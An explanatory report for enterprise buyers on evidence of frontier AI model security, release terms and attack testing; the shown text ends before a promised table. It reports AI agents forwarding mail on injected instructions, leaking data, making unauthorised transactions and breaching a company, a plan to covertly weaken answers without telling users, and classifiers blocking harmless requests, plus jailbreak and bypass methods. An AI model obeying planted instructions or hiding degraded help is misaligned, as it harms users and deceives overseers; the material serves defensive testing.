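# Security audits of frontier AI models and the evidence needed before enterprise use

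## Models, releases and audits: the basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or near the best currently available. A few companies train such models and sell access to them. Other companies use them to write software, answer customers and, increasingly, act through email, browsers and payment systems. A buyer can ask for several kinds of evidence that these uses are secure: test results, reports of simulated attacks, certificates for the supplier's own controls, and the findings of independent auditors. Different parties produce this evidence, and each kind supports a different conclusion.

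Even a small decision about using a new model takes most of the field's vocabulary to describe. Suppose a developer announces a model, and a company wants it to read customer-service emails, summarise each one, look up the customer's record and draft or forward a reply. The company has to decide whether the model may see customer data at all, and whether it may send anything before a person has checked it.

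### The model, the system and the companies involved

A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns input into output. An AI system is the model together with its safeguards, instructions, tools, data connections and surrounding software. A safeguard is a measure, such as a classifier that screens requests, that blocks misuse or harmful action. The email assistant is an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools.

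European law makes a similar distinction between models and systems. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, treats models as essential components that become AI systems only with further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission adds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, although the Act has no legal definition of "agent". The distinction matters because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, regulators want to give model providers and system providers separate duties.

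A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers, so a test result for one product may not hold for the other.

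A buyer of Fable 5.1 may get some answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can respond when certain classifiers block a request. In one outside benchmark, this happened in 23% of runs and in roughly half of the coding runs. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its own website, claude.ai, improved Fable 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Those instructions aren't included when a company connects to the model through a programming interface, so the company has to write its own.

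The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own operations or products. Often a cloud reseller supplies the model to the deployer from its own platform, under its own contract. The AI Act uses slightly different terms, defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "provider" develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name, a "distributor" passes a system along the supply chain, and a "downstream provider" builds a model into a system. A company that buys a model and builds its own email assistant may therefore be both a downstream provider and a deployer.

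Each party can produce only part of the evidence:

- **The developer** can test the model with its safeguards removed, document its training, show how it protects the weights and open its records to an auditor. Nobody else can do these things without the developer's cooperation.
- **The reseller** can document its own platform: who can reach the data, where the data sits, what the logs record. It has little first-hand knowledge of how the developer trained or tested the model.
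- **The deployer** knows which mailbox, which customer records and which permissions the assistant will have. It is normally the only party able to test that combination.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept this division in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to concentrate on developers, because a developer's improvements benefit every product built on the model, but they also call for separate assessments of deployments in high-risk settings. They argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying frontier model, so even careful testing by the deployer is not a substitute.

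### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. The attacker is the user, who usually wants help that the developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need an account with the deployer or contact with the user, only a way to place text where the model will read it.

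Prompt injection is the more obvious worry for the email assistant, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Anthropic describes almost exactly this case, in which a user asks for a summary of the inbox, one message contains a hidden request for a month of internal mail, and the agent forwards it. An attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes with no extra effort. Terminology varies a little between developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak, and "indirect" for instructions in third-party content. A buyer comparing two suppliers' scores should check which type each supplier measured.

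### What each kind of check covers

People in the industry use "test", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring the properties of a model, system or organisation, verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic examination that can involve both. Buyers will meet five kinds of check, including those named by older terms from computer security.

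| Check | Who does it | What they examine | What statement results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, the deployer or an outside laboratory | A model or AI system, on a defined test | A score, for example an attack success rate |
| Red-teaming | People or programs playing the attacker | The model, its safeguards or the whole system | A description of the failures found and how hard they were to cause |
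| Penetration test | Security specialists under contract | Networks, accounts and applications within an agreed scope | A report of weaknesses and how the testers exploited them |
| Certificate | An accredited body or an accountant | An organisation's controls, against a named standard | A formal statement that the controls meet the standard |
| Security audit | An independent party, ideally with access to non-public records | Security claims and practices | A conclusion on whether the claims are true and the standards met |

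Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches its goal. OpenAI measured it in a setting very close to the email assistant, for its "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email among other things. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them written by an attacking program. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. OpenAI then used an adaptive attacker, which changes its method after seeing what failed. The program rewrote a single email based on the agent's responses, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

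This is good evidence of resistance to the kinds of attack that the program can invent. But human red-teamers, who posed as coworkers, marketplace sites and other agents, found weaknesses that the score of zero had not revealed. These concerned how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked the user to confirm an action. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies and retested selected scenarios. The red-teaming can't provide a failure rate, and a buyer with unusual forwarding rules would learn little about those rules from either exercise.

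A penetration test would examine the systems around the assistant, checking, for example, whether a stolen password can open the mailbox and whether the connection to the customer database exposes records the assistant doesn't need. The methods are well established, and the US standards institute NIST published its guide in 2008. But testers could do this job competently without sending the assistant an email with hidden instructions, unless the contract put that in scope.

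Certificates are less direct evidence of how the assistant handles an inbox. One might usefully establish that the supplier controls staff access to customer data, but the certifier does not need to try the assistant. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Alignment is a weaker claim than certification. The framework also describes the programme as supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an accountant examines whether controls worked over a period. The buyer should ask for the certificate or report itself and check what it covers.

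A security audit could check whether the developer tested the version it sells, whether it left out unfavourable runs, and whether its monitoring works as it claims. The buyer otherwise takes these things on trust. The auditor would need records that outsiders don't normally see. If the audit covers only the developer, as in the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, it would still miss a deployer's mistake in setting the assistant's mailbox permissions.

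Outside involvement does not by itself make a test an audit. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and engaged external evaluators for some of the rest. An external evaluator who measures how a model behaves has produced an evaluation, but has not examined whether the company's wider claims are true. Buyers want assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence someone has checked. The amount of assurance an audit of a frontier developer can give varies a good deal, and Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

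### Alpha, beta and general availability

Software companies have long released products in stages. An alpha is an early, often incomplete version for a small group who expect it to break. A beta has most of its features and goes to a wider group, who help find the remaining faults. At general availability (GA), the supplier offers the product for production use under its normal commitments. "Preview" covers alpha, beta and research-preview releases, which a supplier offers before it accepts full production obligations. The contract terms usually reflect these limited obligations.

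Frontier developers also limit access to finished models to prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners. The two have identical weights, so the restriction can't be explained by the model being unfinished. Anthropic had released the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and it made wider release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. OpenAI similarly planned to give a group of testers first access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. A buyer who sees "preview" or "limited access" on a product therefore needs to ask whether the supplier considers it unfinished, or finished but dangerous if misused.

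Evidence needs a version and a date because a product can still change after general availability, and so can its documentation. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page already presents the next version. OpenAI revised the Astra system card on three dates within four weeks of publication, once to correct health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted.

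### Two questions that share the word "security"

When a developer calls a model secure, it may be referring to misuse risk, the risk that someone uses the model to attack others, for instance by breaking into networks or making a weapon. A buyer is more likely to be asking about deployment risk, the risk that the model is successfully attacked or makes a harmful error inside the buyer's own business. A model can pose little of one risk and much of the other. A model that is poor at hacking may still forward a customer's file to a stranger, while one that is very good at hacking may do no harm when handling email if it resists injected instructions and has few permissions.

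Developers' release decisions depend mostly on misuse risk. A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before release or deployment, and the published gates concern harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Anthropic (2026) likewise describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The harm from a leaked customer-service inbox would fall far below thresholds like these, even if the leak ruined the company.

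The release of Astra followed this pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit access to the model because of hacking concerns, as it was the first OpenAI planned to release at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists that rating first among seven points and mentions resistance to prompt injection in the sixth. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but this order is consistent with the written policies.

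Developers do consider deployment risk in their decisions, especially for agents. OpenAI judged the launch of dots appropriate partly because the known attacks required significant setup and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. Some cases fit neither label neatly. According to Fortune, OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had breached the AI company Hugging Face, and it afterwards isolated its testing environments more strictly. A deployer's agent could in principle harm outsiders in the same way, from the deployer's own accounts.

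For the company with the inbox, though, the most relevant figures come from OpenAI's tests of Astra on simulated office work. The tasks involved email, messaging, sales and other applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Under the default confirmation policy, 3.0% of outcomes were misaligned, compared with 8.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 4.5% for data exfiltration and 4.3% for unauthorised transactions. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often Astra would fail in normal use. They still bear more directly on whether the assistant may send mail unsupervised than a rating of its hacking ability does.

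For the buyer, misuse safeguards are mainly a drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless requests, which might include a security team's request to examine a suspicious attachment. A deployer can't tell from the developer's system card how often this will happen in its own inbox. Some customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests before its release, and a deployer can do the same with copies of its own mail. The results belong in its evidence file, the documents and test results on which it bases the decision to deploy.

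## What separates a preview from a production release

A deployer's test results lose much of their value if the supplier can replace the model the next day. Before testing, the deployer should therefore check the product's release stage and what the supplier has agreed to do at that stage. A preview differs from a generally available product mostly in its contract terms, which the large cloud suppliers publish.

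### The terms, item by item

Google Cloud's service terms, last modified on 8 June 2026, define a "Pre-GA" product as anything labelled early access, alpha, beta, preview or experimental, or not yet on Google's list of services. Google provides such products "as is" and may change, suspend or discontinue them "at any time without prior notice". It makes no uptime commitment and does not promise to cover the customer if a third party sues over the product (an indemnity). The terms cap Google's liability at $25,000 or the contract's ordinary limit, whichever is lower, with exceptions such as fraud and injury from negligence.

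The clause on data rules out using a preview for the email assistant, because a customer-service inbox contains mostly personal data. Google says customers "should not use Pre-GA Offerings to process personal data", and its data processing terms don't apply to previews unless it states otherwise.

Microsoft's terms for Azure previews, updated in November 2026, allow customers to use "Early Access Previews" only for internal testing, without personal data. Previews of generative AI features are "not intended to be used in production or in a live operating environment", and Microsoft's staff may review prompts and answers that its abuse monitoring has flagged. Microsoft also warns that preview models may show "greater susceptibility to jailbreaking". A reseller's copy of the Microsoft Cloud Agreement excludes previews from the service-level agreement and from all limited warranties.

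| | Google Cloud preview | Microsoft Azure preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | No commitment | No commitment | A service-level agreement, if it names the model |
| Support | None, unless Google states otherwise | Customers can report odd model behaviour to Azure support | The customer's normal support plan |
| Liability | At most $25,000; no indemnity | No limited warranty; no copyright commitment for early-access previews | The contract's ordinary limits |
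| Data | No data processing terms; no personal data | No personal data in early-access previews; staff may review flagged content | Normal data processing terms, sometimes with extra conditions |
| Certificates | No commitment in the preview clause | No commitment in the general preview terms | Depends on the scope and period of each certificate |
| Change | At any time, without notice | Weights, software and interface may change | Microsoft fixes the weights and interface |
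| Retirement | At any time | Typically no sooner than 90 days after launch, with 30 days' notice | Microsoft: 18 months after launch, with 60 days' notice |

In undated terms for one Azure preview, Microsoft warns that previews "may employ lesser or different privacy and security measures" and says the data security section of its usual data protection terms does not apply. A buyer could therefore learn little about that product from a certificate for Azure as a whole. General availability doesn't fully solve the problem, because an audit period that ended in June can't include a service that launched in September.

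Retirement terms differ between suppliers even for production releases. Microsoft closes a generally available model to new customers after 12 months, offers a replacement for testing roughly 90 days before retirement, and grants no extensions. Some outside developers whose models it sells retire them after 12 months instead of 18. Databricks, a data platform that also resells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives 30 or 90 days' notice. In September 2026, Google postponed an image model's retirement from October to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

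Data terms are not always simpler at general availability, either. When Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use in June, it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through cloud resellers, so it could investigate attacks. It promised not to train on the data and to log every human access to it. A buyer whose customer contracts forbid such retention could not use Fable 5 under those terms.

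Some previews may also be used in production. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar commercial or production use by default, and bar customers from showing the output to third parties. They lift both restrictions for a list of models on Google's agent platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company may build the email assistant on one of these models, but the pre-GA terms still apply, with no uptime commitment and the same $25,000 cap.

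A single product can also contain components at different release stages. Google Cloud listed the model Gemini 4 Neon as generally available on 18 November 2026. Five days later, it added the same model as a preview to CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code. In May, Google Cloud had clarified that a preview component doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for the finished service around it. Those commitments don't cover the preview component itself, so a buyer needs to record the stage of every component, including the gateway and connectors.

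### Production readiness in software engineering

Engineers judge whether a service is ready separately from its contract and its label, because a supplier can sign a generous contract for a service that isn't ready, or run a very reliable service that it still calls a beta. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's production readiness review, which a specialist operations team carries out before it agrees to run a service. The reviewers examine the service's architecture, dependence on other services, monitoring, emergency procedures and capacity, and how its owners make changes. The developers fix the gaps before the operations team takes over. Reviewers of the email assistant would ask what happens to incoming mail when the model doesn't answer, who gets the alarm, and how fast someone can withdraw the assistant's permission to send.

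A service-level objective is a target for something measurable, such as the share of requests that a service answers successfully. A service-level agreement is a contract that sets a consequence, usually a partial refund, for missing such a target. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% availability target allows about 43 minutes of downtime. A 99.5% target allows 216 minutes, and a 99.99% target allows just over four.

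Budgets shrink when services depend on each other. If the email assistant needs both the model and the customer database, and each is available 99.9% of the time with independent failures, both will be up 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time. The deployer should expect about 86 minutes of downtime a month, even though each supplier has met its target. Google's engineers use the budget to settle arguments about how quickly to release changes. Developers may keep releasing them while some of the budget remains, but once it is used up they stop until reliability recovers.

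Two further practices limit the damage from a bad change. In a staged rollout, the team sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to the new version and increases the share only if nothing gets worse. The team also keeps the old version ready so that it can roll back within minutes. Both practices depend on someone noticing that the new version is worse. In ordinary software, crashes and error messages usually reveal the problem, but a language model can return a wrong answer as quickly as a right one. A reply that sends a file to the wrong customer still counts as a success under an availability target.

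Engineers have tried to adapt readiness reviews to systems that learn from data. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google set out 28 tests in four groups of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. Its final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so excellent monitoring can't make up for untested data. The infrastructure tests include checking that the team tries a new model on a little traffic first and can roll it back.

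The rubric suits a company that trains its own model. A company that buys a frontier model can't run most of the data tests because it never sees the training data. Since the overall score is the lowest of the rubric's totals, the buyer would score close to zero, however well it had built everything else. This is harsh on a careful deployer, but it does show that the developer holds the missing evidence.

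*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts NASA's scale for the maturity of space technology. It describes ten levels, from first principles at level 0 to deployment at level 9. Each project keeps a written card and must pass a review before moving up a level, and reviewers can send it back to an earlier one. The scheme assumes that a team is building a system for a particular use, but a frontier model has thousands of uses. The same version might deserve a high level for summarising emails and a low one for approving refunds, so only the deployer can assign the level for its own use.

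### Why general availability guarantees less for a frontier model

A supplier of conventional software can check the finished product against a specification before committing to production terms, but nobody can write a full specification for a model that accepts any request in ordinary language. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched Fable 5, writing that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would change after release.

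A model may become generally available without a period of wide outside use, whereas a traditional beta could run for months. Fable 5 was generally available from its first day, although some customers had tested it earlier. Google Cloud listed Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available on 9 November, the day Anthropic released it. "Generally available" also doesn't always mean open to everyone, since Google uses the term for a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon that only approved customers can use.

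Customers who select Fable 5 may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, as with Fable 5.1. Fable 5's classifiers trigger this switch for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic tells the user each time, and reported at launch that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average could mislead a specialised buyer such as a drug company, which would have paid for Fable 5 and often received Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. The email assistant would seldom trigger the switch unless its customers wrote about malware or laboratory supplies.

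Deployers therefore need to test both models on the same tasks and record which one answered. If Fable 5 refuses an injected instruction and Opus 4.8 follows it, an attacker gains by adding a sentence that trips the classifier. The combination is worth testing even if nobody has shown that this attack works in practice.

A notice to the user at least makes it possible to count the switches. Anthropic had planned to give no notice for one category of request. Critics found, deep in the 319-page system card for Fable 5, that the model would respond less effectively to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported the backlash in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable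 5*. Within 48 hours of launch, Anthropic had decided to make these safeguards visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

Few companies with a customer-service inbox train large models, so the direct effect on them would have been close to nil. The precedent matters more, because a deployer that sees a drop in quality normally looks for the cause in its own instructions or data, and it could search for a long time if the supplier had weakened the answers on purpose. The disclosure was in the system card, which is a good reason to read it in full, but the quick reversal left the card out of date on this point within two days.

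### Version pinning and its limits

Developers often offer a model under a general name that points to the newest version. Google Cloud calls these names auto-updated aliases, and when it publishes a new stable version, it moves the alias to that version automatically. With version pinning, the customer instead requests one exact version, so the model doesn't change until the customer decides to switch. Pinning is the obvious choice for anything that has been tested.

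Microsoft's customers can set a standard deployment to upgrade when the company names a new default version, only when the current version retires, or never. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working on the retirement date. An upgrade at retirement can move a deployment to a later generation of model. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments still running them to GPT-5.1. Customers don't get this choice with previews, and Microsoft either forces each preview deployment onto a replacement or ends it.

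So pinning lets a deployer keep a model version for at most 18 months under Microsoft's usual terms, and for less time if it adopts the model late. Microsoft may also retire a model in an emergency, with shorter notice, if it finds a security or compliance problem. A deployer should therefore plan to test the successor during the roughly 90 days when both versions are available.

Pinning also keeps only the weights constant. The developer still controls the classifiers, the routing and the software that runs the model, and a fault in any of these can change the answers. The best public account of such a fault is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). After weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had become worse, engineers traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the company's serving infrastructure.

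One bug, which began on 5 August 2025, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the problem worse, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users sent to a wrong server tended to stay on it, which partly explains why some customers saw severe problems while others saw none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

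The other two bugs disrupted how the system picks the next word, and a few users who had asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting. Pinning Sonnet 4 did not protect customers, because the weights never changed. The figures for Amazon's cloud also suggest that test results obtained through one supplier may not apply to the same version offered through another.

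Microsoft states that the security patches it applies to the software under a finished model "don't affect outputs". That may well be true, but Anthropic presumably didn't expect a traffic change to affect outputs either, so a deployer has reason to check by running a small, fixed set of test emails every day. This would also catch changes in the developer's surrounding tools. Goldman notes that developers complained earlier in 2026 that changes Anthropic had quietly rolled out to Claude Code had degraded its performance.

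### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The risks above all leave the customer with some kind of working model, but customers can also lose a model altogether. This happened to Fable 5's customers in June 2026, three days after the model's general release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after testers inside and outside the US government had examined the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department in the form of an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere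 in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, so the government's account comes mostly from leaks, anonymous officials and later testimony. In the letter, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), carried by the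 Miami Herald. An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Scoop*, 2026).

Other officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official's argument that the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously, although it knew this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. It also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the export-control order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that the order had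 not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It also argued that if recalling commercial models over such findings became the general rule, it would halt new releases by every frontier developer. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

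Anthropic's technical view did not change after two weeks of joint work with the government and Amazon. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

If that comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the claim about "full cyber abilities" is wrong. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal at stake, but its claim names the models, so others can check it. The government has released no technical findings, and nothing equally specific supports the official version. Export-control experts also cast doubt on the legal basis, telling Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how customers normally use these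 models.

Restoring access took 18 days. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. His statement, carried in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave them no date, promising only to restore access "as quickly as possible".

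The most obvious loss was 18 days of availability, which would use up the downtime a 99.9% service is allowed over 50 years. A service-level agreement would probably have helped little, since such agreements commonly exclude events outside the supplier's control and otherwise refund only part of the fee. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions described code-review, document-analysis and customer-facing systems that failed the same day because calls to the model returned errors, with no notice period in which to switch.

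Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but they had it for less than four days. After it returned, their plans included it until 7 July, for up to half of their weekly usage limits. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that from 20 July the Max and Team Premium plans included Fable 5, while Pro users had to buy credits after a one-time grant of $100. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported refunds for people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June.

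According to Wingrove and Metz, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Those firms' security teams also lost their strongest tool for finding flaws in their own software. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the first clearance restored Mythos 5 to just over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Partners abroad were still waiting for access at the end of June.

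The same thing could happen to other suppliers. While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit GPT-5.6 to a preview for government-approved partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. A buyer can't tell from a contract or a system card how likely another such order is, which is one reason to have a tested fallback plan. In June, a company that had already tested its email assistant on Opus 4.8 could have switched to it that evening.

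Fable 5 returned under the same name but behaved slightly differently. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, so a customer who had measured false alarms between 9 and 12 June had to measure them again.

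## Tests for attacks and unsafe actions

Anthropic has published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 that range from 0% to 91%. The tests differed in the agent's task, the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. A buyer can learn very little from a rate without knowing these settings.

### A prompt-injection test, step by step

Testers give the agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace. An email assistant, for instance, might have to summarise the morning's messages and file each one under the right customer. The testers then plant an instruction where the agent will find it, such as in the body of a message or on a linked page. The simulated user never asks for anything harmful, so if the agent does something harmful, the planted text is the likely cause.

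Each attack needs a definite goal so that testers can tell whether it succeeded. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with several developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attackers in its scenarios try to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or send money. These actions leave traces that a program can check. If the goal is to send a month of mail to an outside address, for example, the program can look in the simulated outbox, so nobody has to judge the agent's summary. An agent that forwards the mail fails the test even if it then warns the user.

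The agent also has to encounter the attack for the test to measure resistance. An agent that never opens the message containing the attack would appear perfectly resistant, so in its June browser tests Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model had viewed.

Testers repeat each scenario because a model's responses vary and attackers can try again. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. The attempt-level rate is the share of those 8,000 attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If 80 attempts succeed, the attempt-level rate is 1%, but the scenario-level rate could range from 2.5% (all 80 in one scenario) to 100% (two in each).

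Finally, the testers choose a configuration. Anthropic's prompt-injection probes check what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. Testers can turn these safeguards off to measure the model alone or leave them on to measure the product. They can often also switch "thinking" on or off, which controls whether the model reasons at length before it acts. The effect of thinking is hard to predict. With it on, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

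Testers sometimes get these settings wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default had changed. Opus 5's card gave a rate of 0.39% for computer use without thinking, and Anthropic revised it to 3.57% in the September card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had changed other things in the meantime, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. Still, a buyer who has only the original card is relying on a rate about one-ninth of the revised one.

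### Jailbreak tests

In a jailbreak test, the user is the attacker. Testers start with a list of requests the developer forbids and make each one plainly to get a baseline. Then they try to get around the refusal, for example by rewording the request over several turns or inventing a legitimate purpose. A person or another model grades the answers.

Grading is harder here than for prompt injection because the harm is in what the model writes. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 declined every time, but in doing so it described how someone could put such a list together. A grader who checked only for a refusal would have passed that answer.

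Testers need to include harmless requests too, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic's test of Claude Code has 61 forbidden requests and 61 permitted ones on sensitive subjects, such as analysing the output of a penetration test, and runs each one ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. These rates are baselines, because Anthropic left its extra production safeguards off and nobody adapted the requests to the model's answers. A determined user would probably get help with more of the forbidden requests.

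Testing safeguards requires people who try to bypass them. For Fable 5, Anthropic relied on the UK AI Security Institute, a bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws), its own red team and other outside testers. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Amazon's researchers found a bypass within three days of the release. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones.

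A model can get better at resisting prompt injection and worse at refusing malicious requests. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

An attacker may have written the text that a user pastes into a conversation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 became more resistant to instructions in web pages and tools, but less resistant to instructions in text that staff paste in. An employee who copies a customer's email into a chat window might therefore get less protection than one who lets the assistant open the message.

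### Surface, attempts and safeguards

A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a coding tool, a web browser or a computer's graphical interface. VentureBeat used the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, to show how much the surface affects whether attacks succeed. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. In a graphical interface with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

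The last two figures are probably less precise than they look. Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for computer use, and 11 of 14 is 78.6%, while 8 of 14 is 57.1%. If the February test was the same size, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios against an attacker with 200 attempts, which is fairly weak evidence for a purchasing decision.

Later cards cover the same surfaces plus the browser. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards against prompt injection, then the share that succeeded with the strongest safeguards tested. All figures are for models with thinking on.

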